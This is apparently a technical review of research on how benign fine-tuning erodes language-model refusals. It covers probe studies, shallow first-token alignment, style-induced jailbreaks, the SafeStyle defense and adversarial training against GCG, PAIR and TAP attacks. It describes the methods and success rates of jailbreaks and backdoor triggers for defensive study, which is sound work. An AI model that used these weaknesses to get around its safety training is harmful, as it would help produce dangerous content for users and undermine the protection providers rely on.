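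The same 5,000 examples were ineffective in one dataset and created a backdoor in another, which is a difficult problem for any filter that gives each example a fixed score. Deleting or adding clean data can also change what a model learns from the remaining examples. But the researchers planted the triggers deliberately, and their language models had at most eight billion parameters. They didn't test whether a harmless format such as a numbered list could act as the trigger, or how often the necessary contrast arises by accident in a customer's data.

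## What harmless fine-tuning changes inside the model

After harmless fine-tuning, a model may refuse less because its internal states no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it answers both even though its internal states still distinguish them. The refusal rate is the same either way, but a model that has lost the distinction would have to relearn it from many kinds of harmful request, while one that has kept it might need only a few examples of refusals.

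The largest attempt to tell these cases apart is *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, from November 2026. The researchers fine-tuned eight chat models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets. They produced 138 fine-tuned models, 18 with full fine-tuning and the rest with LoRA. They counted refusal as weakened if the share of harmful requests that a model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 models.

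### Linear probes at two positions

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. It gives an activation vector *h* the score

$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b,$$

and training chooses *w* and *b* so that harmful requests score high and harmless ones low. If so simple a rule works, the information is easy to read from the activations, although the model may not use it.

The researchers trained probes on each original model with 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests, and tested them on 288 more of each. They then froze the probes and applied them to the fine-tuned models to test whether the information was still there in the same form. Training a new probe on each fine-tuned model would show only that the information was still there in some form.

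They read the activations at two positions. The first is the last token of the request, where the model has processed everything the user asked. The chat template then adds fixed markers that signal the start of the model's turn. The second position is the last of these markers, where the model computes the first token of its answer. Earlier research had linked the first position to whether the request is harmful, and the second to whether the model will refuse.

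To measure how well a probe separates the two kinds of request, the researchers divided the gap between the average scores by the pooled standard deviation:

$$d' = \frac{\bar s_{\text{harmful}} - \bar s_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}.$$

Retention is *d′* after fine-tuning divided by *d′* before it, so 1 means no loss. The table gives median retention for models whose refusal weakened and for models whose refusal did not.

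| Probe | End of request, weakened | End of request, kept | End of template, weakened | End of template, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, frozen | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Harmfulness, retrained on each model | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Harmfulness, frozen, requests from new sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Request length, frozen | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Fine-tuning barely changed the model's internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests, as measured at the end of the request. In all 138 models, the frozen probe scored a random harmful request above a random harmless one at least 99.8% of the time. These included a version of Ministral, a small language model, that answered 91.7% of harmful requests.

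At the end of the template, the representations of harmful requests moved toward those of harmless requests, which did not move. In models with weakened refusal, the probe at this position missed a median of 39% of harmful requests when it kept its original cutoff. It still ranked nearly all harmful requests above the harmless ones, because the gap between the two groups was originally so wide that they barely overlapped even after it shrank to 38% of its original size.

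The shift was larger in models whose refusal had weakened. For each of the eight original models, every fine-tuned version with weakened refusal had lower retention at the end of the template than every version that kept its refusal. The shift was also larger for harmful requests that the fine-tuned models answered than for those they refused. On a scale where the original model's average harmless request is at 0 and its average harmful one is at 1, the answered requests had a median position of 0.39 at the end of the template, compared with 0.62 for the refused ones. At the end of the request, the answered ones were still at 0.95.

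Some of the change at the end of the template is unrelated to harm. A probe for request length also performed worse there, even in models that kept refusing. But its performance was lower in the weakened models than in the others in only two of the eight cases, so a general disturbance at that position doesn't explain the pattern.

The near-perfect scores at the end of the request may partly reflect the probe learning to tell datasets apart, since the harmful and harmless requests came from different ones. On harmful requests from new sources, the probe at the end of the request flagged only 27% to 51%, even in the original models. The probe at the end of the template flagged 97% to 99% of them, but also 47% to 83% of harmless requests written to sound dangerous. The study is still good evidence that harmless fine-tuning leaves the distinction mostly intact, but a provider couldn't rely on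 the request probe to catch harmful requests.

### Evidence about the cause

Guo and colleagues replaced internal states to test whether the shift at the end of the template causes the model to comply, which a probe cannot show. In a version of Llama 3.1 that had lost its refusals after training on 100 Alpaca examples, they replaced the final-layer state at the position where the answer begins with the original model's state. This restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal tokens over compliance tokens.

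They conclude that the final layer controls whether the model refuses or complies. But a model computes its next token directly from the final-layer state, so copying that state from a model that refuses would restore the preference for refusing no matter which layer the damage began in. In the 138-model study, models with weakened refusal diverged from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers, which suggests that the change starts before the final layer.

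The speed of recovery is better evidence that the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Guo and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples returned the ASR to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Ten examples could hardly teach a model what is harmful across the test's 11 categories. But they could teach it to refuse too much, and the knowledge and reading benchmarks that Guo and colleagues used to check usefulness would not detect that.

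### Refusal in the first few tokens

The end of the template matters because the answer starts there. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes how an answer opens. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Even a model without safety training usually continues a refusal once it has been started. The base version of Llama 2, which has had no such training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot".

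Safety training can therefore take a shortcut. The probability of a harmful answer *h* to a request *x* is

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\; P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1),$$

where *h*₁ is the first token and *h*₍>₁₎ is the rest. Making the first factor tiny is enough to make the whole answer improbable, even if the second stays close to 1. Qi and colleagues found signs of this when they compared the chat and base models on harmful answers, because their predictions differed far more on the first few tokens than on later ones. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to give harmful content 42.1% of the time.

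Training can reduce this weakness. Qi and colleagues trained the model on ordinary data mixed with 256 harmful requests whose answers start to comply and then switch to a refusal. This cut the 42.1% to 2.8%, and the success rate of GCG on AdvBench from 65.6% to 19.0%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages also makes unsafe tokens less likely well into an answer. The information needed for a late refusal also seems to be available. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), inserting the template's markers partway through an answer produced states that separated harmful from harmless text much better than the states at the answer's own tokens did.

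Harmless fine-tuning can disturb the opening of a model's answers because many datasets begin answers differently than the model does. Llama 2 had learned to start ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while many datasets go straight to the answer. The model assigns these direct openings very low probability, so they produce large gradients. Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting large updates also overwrite the openings of refusals. This is consistent with their fine-tuning run on SAMSum, where the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first ten training steps and reached only 25.5% after more than 600.

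Other results also suggest that training on answers with unfamiliar openings may weaken safety. In *DataShield*, training on the riskiest harmless examples changed the model's predictions on harmful requests most in the first few tokens, while training on the safest examples changed them very little. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports that training a model on its own answers to Alpaca and Dolly questions did much less damage than training it on the datasets' answers. However, a model's own answers are familiar throughout, so this second result doesn't isolate the effect of the openings.

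### Protecting the opening during fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues tested their account by limiting how far fine-tuning can change each token's probability. Their method multiplies the gradient for the token at position *t* by

$$w_t = 2\sigma\big(\beta_t\,[\log p_{\text{original}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{new}}(y_t)]\big),$$

where σ is the sigmoid function, which runs from 0 to 1. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as training makes the token more probable than it was originally. A larger β makes it shrink sooner. The main version uses a β of 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. As a comparison, the researchers used 0.1 for every token. The table shows the ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat on HEx-PHI.

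| Training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Strong limit on the first five tokens | Weak limit on every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 86.2% |
| SAMSum (summaries) | 23.4% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| SQL Create Context (database queries) | 15.4% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 3.3% | 2.0% | 4.0% |

With harmful data, protecting the opening led the model to refuse instead of comply. With harmless data, the weak limit on every token worked about as well, so these results don't show that the opening needs special protection. The constrained training also began with ten steps at a reduced learning rate, which could explain part of the benefit because most of the damage normally happens in those steps.

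In *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried ignoring the first five tokens of every training answer. This made the model safer but less useful than ordinary fine-tuning did, and some later tokens also shifted toward the predictions of an unsafe model. Part of their training data was openly harmful, so the later shifts may not occur with harmless data. Still, later parts of an answer are probably vulnerable too, though less so than the opening.

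### Compliance that spreads from harmless requests

The request in a training example can also weaken refusal. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied harmless requests that a model initially refuses, paired with ordinary, harmless answers. Each example teaches the model to answer a request it would have refused, as openly harmful fine-tuning does.

What the model learned also affected its answers to harmful requests. On AdvBench, Llama 3.1's average harmfulness score was 2.82 after training on such data, compared with 1.13 after training on ordinary Alpaca examples and 4.64 after training on openly harmful ones. Llama Guard flagged none of the new examples. The trained model refused about as many ordinary requests as before (3.5% against 3.0%), so a test on ordinary requests would not have revealed the damage.

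Wang and colleagues found that compliance spreads only when the model initially refuses many of the training requests and the requests share no superficial cue that would let it learn a narrow exception. In two datasets where the model initially refused 94% and 91% of the requests, the ASR after training was 5% with an easy cue and 69% without one. When the model had initially refused only 33% of the requests, the ASR was just 11% even without a cue. The ASR counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and each figure comes from one run, but random variation is unlikely to explain a 64-point gap.

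### Lists and poems under each account

These accounts should help explain why Zhao and colleagues found that training on numbered lists broke refusal while training on poems did little damage.

*Safety Offset Learning* can't explain the difference between the list and poem datasets. Both drew on the same harmless questions, so the original model should have refused about equally few in each. Losing the distinction between harmful and harmless requests is also an unlikely explanation, because lists shouldn't erase that distinction more than poems would. The 138-model study makes such a loss even less likely, although it included neither dataset. Two of the answers to harmful requests that the study prints, both from a model trained on Alpaca, begin with the number 1.

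The shallow-alignment account fits better, but only if the damage comes from a fixed opening that takes the place of a refusal. All five list answers that Zhao and colleagues print start with the number 1. An unfamiliar opening isn't enough, because Llama 2 doesn't normally answer questions in verse, yet fine-tuning on poems wasn't dangerous. Unfamiliar authorship can't explain the difference between lists and poems, because Llama 2 wrote both sets of answers.

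The Repeat dataset is harder to explain this way. Its five printed answers have no common opening (two start with the number 1 and three with words from the question), yet training on it gave Llama 2 an even higher ASR than training on lists did. A fixed opening is therefore only one of the ways a format can do damage, unless the jailbreak suffix used to produce those answers left something else in them.

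Applying frozen probes to a model trained on lists and a model trained on poems would test whether the opening explains the difference. If it does, both models should keep the distinction at the end of the request, but the list model should lose much more of it at the end of the template. Protecting the first five tokens would be a less useful defense when training on lists, because the list format starts in those tokens and protecting them would also slow the model in learning it.

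### Screening for the change an example causes

In the 138-model study, fine-tuning on the math problems in GSM8K weakened refusal in only one of eight models, OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI. Any safety label based only on the content of those problems would therefore be wrong for at least one model. A provider has to compare the training data with its own model's current behavior, as *DataShield* does.

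For the data in *Safety Offset Learning*, a provider could make a simple version of this comparison by running the original model on the training requests and counting the refusals. Llama 3.1 refused 34.2% of the requests in the main dataset, compared with 3.0% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. However, a customer who wants to correct over-refusal would submit the same kind of data, pairing harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses with helpful answers. The count also wouldn't detect a dataset of lists, because the original model already answers those requests.

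A provider could instead monitor the model during training. In the 138-model study, the researchers applied the frozen probes after 25 of the 200 training steps in one run for each model and dataset. In the runs that ended with weakened refusal, median retention at the end of the template had already fallen to 0.50, close to its final 0.45, while compliance with harmful requests had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. In seven of the eight models, every run that would end with weakened refusal already had lower retention than all the other runs.

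This check needs no generated answers and no judge, but one cutoff wouldn't work for every model. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, kept 57% to 76% of the separation in runs that weakened its refusals. Some versions of Google's Gemma 3 kept only 42% to 50%, even though their compliance rose by at most 8 points. A provider would have to calibrate the probe for each model it offers, using fine-tuned versions with known refusal rates.

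## Adding safety examples in the same style

A provider could instead keep all the customer's data and add refusals to it. Guan and colleagues found that as few as five safety examples reduced the damage that harmless data can do. In *When Style Breaks Safety* (first posted in June 2025, revised in 2026), Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues at MIT tested whether safety examples work better when they match the style of the customer's data.

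### Harmful requests with and without style wording

Many requests in jailbreak benchmarks combine a format with a harmful intent. In "create a list of chemical warfare agents", the format is "create a list of" and the harmful intent is "chemical warfare agents". Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4o extract the intent from the requests in seven benchmarks, using only words from the original, and treated the rest as style wording. They discarded requests that GPT-4o had not shortened or whose meaning it had changed, which left 2,134 pairs of original requests and extracted intents.

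They tested 36 chat models on both versions of each request. In 32 of the models, the attack success rate (ASR) was higher with the style wording. The increase did not correlate significantly with a model's size or release date.

To find out why some models were more affected, the researchers measured attention, the weights that determine how much each token contributes as the model processes a text. If *a*ₜ is the total attention to token *t* before the answer starts, *S* is the set of style tokens and *I* the set of intent tokens, the attention difference is

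$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} a_t \;-\; \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{t \in I} a_t.$$

Models with a larger difference tended to have a larger increase in ASR. The rank correlation was moderate, at 0.456, where 1 would mean that the models rank in the same order on both measures. It was higher (0.571) in the first version of the paper, which covered 32 models. In that version, Mistral's models generally had the highest values on both measures and Google's Gemma models had low values on both. Some of the correlation could therefore come from other differences in how the companies trained their models.

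Removing the style wording can also remove part of the request. One benchmark prompt is a request for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities, but the extracted version is just an instruction to exploit them. A model might answer the shorter version vaguely because the request is unclear, and a judge would probably count that as a failed attack.

A smaller test avoided this problem by adding style wording instead of removing it. The researchers took 50 harmful intents and asked for each in six styles. The average ASR across the 36 models rose by 1.5 percentage points for lists, 3.5 for code, 5.1 for legal documents, 10.2 for poems, 13.4 for news stories and 28.7 for Shakespearean English.

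The small effect of lists suggests that Zhao and colleagues' list suffix either induced the format much more strongly than a written request does or contained something else that weakened refusal. But an average over 36 models could hide a large effect on Llama 2 itself.

Style wording may weaken refusals because models have so often seen it in harmless requests. For example, a model that has answered thousands of harmless requests for lists may have learned to associate asking for a list with complying. The researchers could check this explanation for OLMo, whose training data are public. The style phrases that raised the ASR shared more word pairs with OLMo's instruction-tuning data than the phrases that didn't raise it.

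### Training on one style at a time

Xiao and colleagues tested this explanation by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless Alpaca instructions. They prepared several versions of each instruction: the original, one without style wording, and versions that asked for a list or a poem at the beginning or end. GPT-4o wrote the answers. They then tested each fine-tuned model on the 2,134 harmful requests, rewritten in the same ways, and averaged the results of three runs.

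All the training sets raised the ASR, but it rose most sharply when the harmful requests had the same style as the training data. The same pattern appeared in a later test with news stories and legal documents. The increase was already clear at the first checkpoint, after about three weight updates. Training on lists did the most damage overall and also weakened refusals of requests in other styles. The original instructions, which varied in wording, did the least damage.

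After training on requests that began with "Create a list to ...", the model also complied more with harmful requests that asked for a list in different words. The increase was considerably smaller when training and test requests shared an opening phrase but not a style. A filter that looked for particular phrases in prompts would therefore miss many requests that exploit this weakness.

These results may also explain why training on poems did so little damage in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. They tested their fine-tuned models on plain harmful requests, and a model trained on poems might refuse those but comply when asked for a poem. However, the experiments also differ in their training data, since Zhao and colleagues used ordinary questions answered in verse, while the prompts here explicitly asked for poems.

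### Dilution with plain examples

Replacing some of the styled instructions with plain versions greatly reduced the rise in ASR. This defense is simple because it requires no harmful requests or refusals. But the model also improved less at writing in the style, which was the point of the fine-tuning. The experiment can't separate the effect of adding plain examples from the effect of removing styled ones, because each plain example replaced a styled one.

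Dilution may also leave a weakness that ordinary tests don't detect. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and Sztyber-Betley, 2026) studied models trained on a mixture in which only 5% of the examples were insecure code. The models still showed misaligned behavior when a prompt asked for answers formatted as Python strings, a format that resembled the code in the training data. Insecure code is harmful training data, so a model trained on a diluted set of harmless lists might not behave the same way. Still, a provider that relies on dilution should test the model with requests in the customer's style as well as plain ones.

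### SafeStyle's fifty refusals

Xiao and colleagues' own defense, SafeStyle, leaves the styled data in place and adds 50 safety examples in the same style. The examples come from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset, which pairs harmful instructions with refusals written by GPT-3.5. If the customer's data consist of requests for poems, SafeStyle rewrites the harmful instructions as requests for poems too.

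With 10,000 training instructions, these 50 examples make up only about 0.5% of the data, so a model that relied on style alone could always comply and still match the training answer more than 99% of the time. The examples probably work because the model can already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, as the frozen probes in the 138-model study showed. Once some poem requests are paired with refusals, that distinction helps the model predict which poem requests to refuse.

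Ordinary safety examples don't force the model to use the distinction in the same way. If every poem request in the data gets a poem and every refusal answers a request in some other style, the model could equally well learn to refuse all harmful requests or to refuse them unless they ask for a poem. Matched examples rule out that exception by including refusals of harmful poem requests.

To choose the style of the safety examples, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on 10,000 list or poem instructions with 50 safety examples in various styles. Only safety examples in the same style as the instructions fully preserved the model's safety for both lists and poems. Adding more than 50 lowered the attack success rate further but made the model worse at writing in that style.

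The main experiment compared SafeStyle with five existing defenses and with undefended fine-tuning, using three models and six styles. The table shows how much Llama 3.1's ASR changed, in percentage points, on harmful requests in the training style. "Ordinary safety data" are the same kind of refusals as SafeStyle's, but in their original wording. The "first-token limit" is the method Qi and colleagues developed to keep fine-tuning from changing the opening of an answer.

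| Training style | No defense | Ordinary safety data | First-token limit | SafeStyle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | +28.0 | −3.2 | +0.5 | −3.6 |
| Poems | +39.4 | +16.6 | +0.6 | −1.5 |
| News stories | +34.2 | +4.5 | −1.0 | −8.2 |
| Legal documents | +56.7 | +9.6 | −6.5 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | +0.2 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | +0.2 | −8.4 |

SafeStyle left the model at least as safe as before fine-tuning in every style. The 34-point drop for Shakespearean English was possible because the original model already complied with many harmful requests in that style. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard gave similar results for Llama 3.1, so the advantage doesn't depend on using GPT-4o as the judge.

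Matching the style mattered much more for poems than for lists. On poems, SafeStyle's ASR was 18.1 points lower than that of ordinary safety data for Llama 3.1, and 13.2 and 20.0 points lower for the other two models. On lists, it was only 0.4, 5.1 and 2.7 points lower. Ordinary safety data probably include some harmful requests for lists but few for poems, so they may already match list-style training fairly well. Lists have done the most damage in other experiments, and for them, having refusals in the data seems to matter more than rewriting those refusals to match the style.

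The same is largely true of real datasets, which mix many styles. For these datasets, GPT-4o extracts the style wording from the instructions, and SafeStyle adds common word pairs from that wording to the 50 safety examples. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on Dolly raised its ASR by 41.6 points without a defense, but lowered it by 3.7 points with ordinary safety data and by 4.5 with SafeStyle. Matching the style helped most for Qwen2.5 on Alpaca, where the ASR rose by 4.0 points with ordinary safety data but fell by 1.8 with SafeStyle.

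SafeStyle ranked first in safety among the seven approaches in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and training data, for an average rank of 1.042. It ranked second for Gemma trained on code, where a safety instruction added to the prompt after fine-tuning did slightly better.

### The cost in answer quality

A defense could keep a model safe just by preventing it from learning the new style. To check for this, the researchers gave each model harmless requests in the training style and had GPT-4o compare its answers with reference answers. They corrected for length because judges tend to favor longer answers. The table shows how much fine-tuning changed Llama 3.1's win rate, in percentage points.

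| Training style | No defense | Ordinary safety data | First-token limit | SafeStyle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | +8.6 | +7.8 | +2.9 | +7.0 |
| Poems | +16.8 | +16.9 | +12.2 | +16.6 |
| News stories | +7.5 | +8.4 | +8.5 | +7.2 |
| Legal documents | +19.7 | +17.3 | +14.2 | +16.4 |
| Shakespearean English | +2.1 | +4.2 | +1.2 | +3.7 |
| Code | +2.0 | +1.8 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Compared with no defense, SafeStyle reduced the model's improvement by 0.2 points on poems and 3.3 points on legal documents. In two other styles, the model improved more with SafeStyle. Some of these differences may be noise, but a large undetected loss is unlikely.

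The first-token limit came close to SafeStyle on safety in several settings, but it often slowed how models learned the style. On lists, one model's win rate rose only about a third as much as it did without a defense, which is consistent with a list's format starting in the protected tokens. The other two models showed no such slowdown on lists, but they had little to gain, since their win rates rose by less than two points even without a defense. On legal documents, Qwen2.5 gained 11.5 points with the limit and 29.1 without it.

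Limiting the first tokens also failed in one case. When Gemma learned Shakespearean English, its ASR rose by 26.7 points with the limit, more than the 16.0-point rise with no defense. This suggests that a style can weaken refusal by affecting more than the opening of an answer.

The win rate can detect a model that refuses ordinary requests, but it is a poor test of over-refusal, which mostly affects harmless requests that sound dangerous. For example, a model trained on SafeStyle data might learn to refuse to write a poem about a murder in a play. Xiao and colleagues took 200 unsafe prompts for their ASR tests from XSTest, a benchmark made to detect exaggerated caution, but they report no over-refusal results. Running XSTest's safe prompts in each training style would be an easy way to test for it.

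### Styles the defense has not seen

A provider that uses SafeStyle has to know the style of the customer's data, and an attacker can choose a different one. The researchers therefore tested Llama 3.1 on other styles after training it on news stories or legal documents. They measured the change in ASR on the original 2,134 requests and the average change over the six styles.

| Training style and defense | Original requests | Average over six styles |
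|---|---|---|
| News, no defense | +0.8 | +1.6 |
| News, ordinary safety data | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| News, SafeStyle | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| Legal, no defense | +52.3 | +56.3 |
| Legal, ordinary safety data | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Legal, SafeStyle | −0.9 | −1.5 |

SafeStyle had the lowest ASR in each case, but it beat ordinary safety data by at most 0.6 points. After training on legal documents, all six defenses kept the average change between −1.5 and +0.5 points. The test therefore shows that safety data can protect against styles outside the training set, but not that matching the style improves this protection.

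The averages are also hard to reconcile with the main results. They appear to include the training style, and in the main experiment undefended training on news stories raised the ASR on news-style requests by 34.2 points. For the average rise over six styles to be only 1.6 points, the ASR on the other five would have to fall by about 4.9 points on average. Yet in the earlier fine-tuning experiment, harmless training raised the ASR in every style. Separate results for each style would show whether the defense carries over to other styles.

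If the figures for the original requests are right, a provider that tested the undefended news model only on those requests would have missed most of the damage.

### Features that are hard to name

SafeStyle identifies a style from the wording of the instructions, so it could miss a feature that appears only in the answers. In Zhao and colleagues' Structure dataset, for example, every answer is a list, but the questions don't ask for lists. GPT-4o would have no list wording to extract, so the added safety examples would not match the list format that made the model less safe. Writing the refusals as lists might help.

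Other features have no obvious name. Zhao and colleagues found suffixes that broke refusal without producing any style they could recognize, and the very short answers in Guan and colleagues' data differ from ordinary answers in length rather than style. A provider could describe short answers, but only after noticing that they were a problem. Ordinary safety data don't require the provider to identify the feature, so they are a sensible minimum even though they protect less well against some styles.

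*Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) describes a broader version of the same idea. It presents both harmful and harmless requests in the same set of forms, called wrappers, so that the form doesn't reveal whether the model should comply. The training data contain 1,750 wrapped harmful requests and 3,500 wrapped harmless ones, plus 500 harmful requests in plain form. For a wrapped request, the target answer restates the request without the wrapper, then responds to it. This training might help the model handle unfamiliar forms, but someone still has to choose which wrappers to include.

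### Searching for risky features by correlation

A provider might discover unnamed features by measuring many properties of its datasets and checking which ones correlate with weaker refusals. In *Accidental Misalignment*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) did this for 13 properties, including length, sentiment, toxicity and variety of vocabulary. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on four ordinary datasets and two openly harmful ones, then attacked each model with GCG and two other methods that search for adversarial text.

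The average ASR was 18.8% for the original model, 20.0% to 21.7% after training on the ordinary datasets, and 42.5% and 61.7% after training on the harmful ones. On plain harmful requests from HarmBench, none of the ordinary datasets raised the ASR by more than 0.75 points. The ordinary datasets did far less damage here than in most of the other experiments, perhaps because training stopped once the loss had fallen to a set level. This leaves very little variation among them for any feature to explain.

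ASR tended to be higher for datasets with longer answers (a rank correlation of 0.714) and more toxic prompts (0.708), and lower for those with more positive prompts (−0.664). Pandey and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0009 for answer length. But that p-value assumes 18 independent data points, presumably six datasets times three attacks, and each dataset has only one average answer length. With six data points, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.11, which is weak evidence.

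The harmful datasets also account for much of the pattern. Their answers averaged 123 and 374 tokens, compared with 56 in Alpaca and 46 in the legal data, and their prompts were more toxic. Answer length may therefore only indicate which datasets are harmful. Guan and colleagues found the opposite pattern in harmless data, where answers of fewer than four tokens weakened refusal. Vocabulary adds little independent evidence, because longer answers repeat more words. Its correlation with the ASR had the same strength as answer length's but the opposite sign.

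Pandey and colleagues also tested for a causal effect by deleting the 20% of examples with the highest or lowest values of a feature. They did this for one harmful dataset and the cybersecurity dataset, and measured the results with one attack on 80 requests. In the harmful dataset, deleting by prompt sentiment lowered the ASR from 58.75% to 50.00%, and deleting by answer length lowered it to 53.75%. The paper gives these changes as relative reductions of 14.89% and 8.51%, which amount to seven and four fewer successful attacks. In the cybersecurity dataset, the ASR fell from 22.50% to 21.25%, a relative reduction of 5.56% that amounts to one fewer successful attack.

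A difference of one request provides almost no evidence about a feature's effect. The larger reductions came from openly harmful data, where deleting a fifth of the examples might lower the ASR regardless of which feature was used to select them. Neither result shows that a provider could make harmless data safer by adjusting its sentiment or answer length.

The version published in 2026, *Accidental Vulnerability*, replaces the deletion experiment with causal mediation analysis. This statistical method estimates how much of a feature's effect passes through an intermediate step, in this case the change in the model's internal representations during training. The analysis attributes 93% of the effect of toxic prompts to that change. The paper also reports a direct effect of toxic answers, but the p-value is 0.59, so the data don't support it. The analysis still compares the same six datasets,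 which differ in subject, size and much else besides the measured features. To isolate the effect of answer length, researchers would need to train on longer and shorter answers to the same questions. He and colleagues isolated format in a similar way, by rewriting ordinary answers as lists.

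## Adversarial training on optimized suffixes

Cleaning or supplementing a customer's data protects a model during fine-tuning. To protect a finished model against an adversarial suffix in the prompt, a developer can use adversarial training, which involves finding suffixes that make the model comply, pairing them with refusals and training on those examples. In the 2019 experiments, adversarial training also made image classifiers more robust than rebuilt training data did.

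### The min-max objective

Let *x* be a harmful request, *r* a refusal, and *s* a suffix of *m* tokens from the vocabulary *V*. Adversarial training looks for weights θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,r)}\Big[\max_{s \in V^m} -\log p_\theta(r \mid x \oplus s)\Big],$$

where ⊕ joins the request and the suffix. The inner maximum represents the attacker, who picks the suffix that makes the refusal least likely. The outer minimum represents the developer, who adjusts the weights so that the refusal stays likely even then.

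For images, the inner search takes fairly little compute because one gradient step can adjust every pixel a little. A token can only be swapped for another, so GCG has to run the model on many candidate swaps before it changes a single token. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10<sup>100</sup> possible 20-token suffixes, far too many to try. The search also has to continue throughout training, because each update changes the model and old suffixes may stop working. Some later methods avoid the token search by altering the model's internal states.

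The inner search usually uses an attack such as GCG, which looks for the suffix most likely to make the model begin its answer by agreeing. That suffix isn't always the one that makes a refusal least likely, so training can miss the worst case. Researchers also train the model on harmless requests paired with helpful answers, because a model trained only on refusals could learn to refuse everything.

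### R2D2 and its pool of suffixes

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) reported in *HarmBench* that GCG takes 20 minutes to produce one suffix for a seven-billion-parameter model on one data-center GPU. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* had avoided this delay by training on a fixed set of harmful prompts, with poor results. Mazeika and colleagues' method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), instead keeps a pool of 180 harmful requests with suffixes and improves the suffixes a little at a time.

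In each of 500 rounds, R2D2 draws eight requests from the pool, runs five GCG steps on each suffix against the current model, and updates the model once. If *x* is a request with its suffix and *t* is the agreeing opening that GCG aims for, the update minimizes the sum of

$$L_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - p_\theta(t \mid x)\big), \qquad L_{\text{toward}} = -\log p_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid x)$$

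and the ordinary training loss on UltraChat, a set of general conversations that helps keep the model useful. Every 50 rounds, R2D2 restarts a fifth of the pool to keep the suffixes varied.

The 500 rounds use 4,000 updated suffixes. Finding that many from scratch would take about 1,330 GPU-hours, while the whole training run took 128.

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench's 400 harmful text requests. Zephyr 7B shares a base model with R2D2 but has little safety training. Llama-2-7B-Chat has a lot of safety training.

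| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 65.8% | 14.2% | 0.8% |
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| GCG suffixes from other models | 61.1% | 0.0% | 19.7% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

R2D2 was the most resistant of the three to GCG, but PAIR and TAP still succeeded against it about half the time or more. In PAIR, a language model repeatedly rewrites the request in response to the target's answers. TAP does the same but explores several branches of rewrites. R2D2's ASR was only 11 points below Zephyr's on PAIR and 6 points below on TAP, and far above Llama 2's on both.

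R2D2 also resisted most handwritten jailbreaks and AutoDAN's prompts, which are readable too, so readability alone doesn't explain this gap. Those attacks generally keep the harmful request in its original words and add text around it, as GCG does, whereas PAIR and TAP reword the request itself. R2D2 may have learned to refuse plainly worded requests whatever surrounds them. However, prompts that a language model wrote without any feedback succeeded only 7.2% of the time, which doesn't fit this explanation.

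Some of R2D2's advantage over Zephyr probably comes from refusal training in general rather than from the suffixes. Its attack success rate on plain requests was 52 points lower than Zephyr's, and ordinary safety training could have achieved that. Training the same base model on the same refusals without suffixes would show how much the suffixes add.

### A suffix as a signal to refuse

Adding a GCG suffix made R2D2 less likely to answer harmful requests. It answered 14.2% with no attack and 5.5% with a suffix. The effect is larger on the 100 HarmBench requests that come with a background passage. R2D2 answered 48% of these with no suffix, 21% with a suffix optimized against it, and none with a suffix from other models. On Llama 2, GCG raised the rate from 3% to 58%, as expected.

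The training data may explain this. In R2D2's training, every prompt with an optimized suffix has a refusal as its target, while the ordinary conversations have no such suffix. The model can therefore learn to refuse any prompt that contains gibberish, whatever the request. SafeStyle's matched examples address a similar problem by ensuring that style alone doesn't indicate whether to comply.

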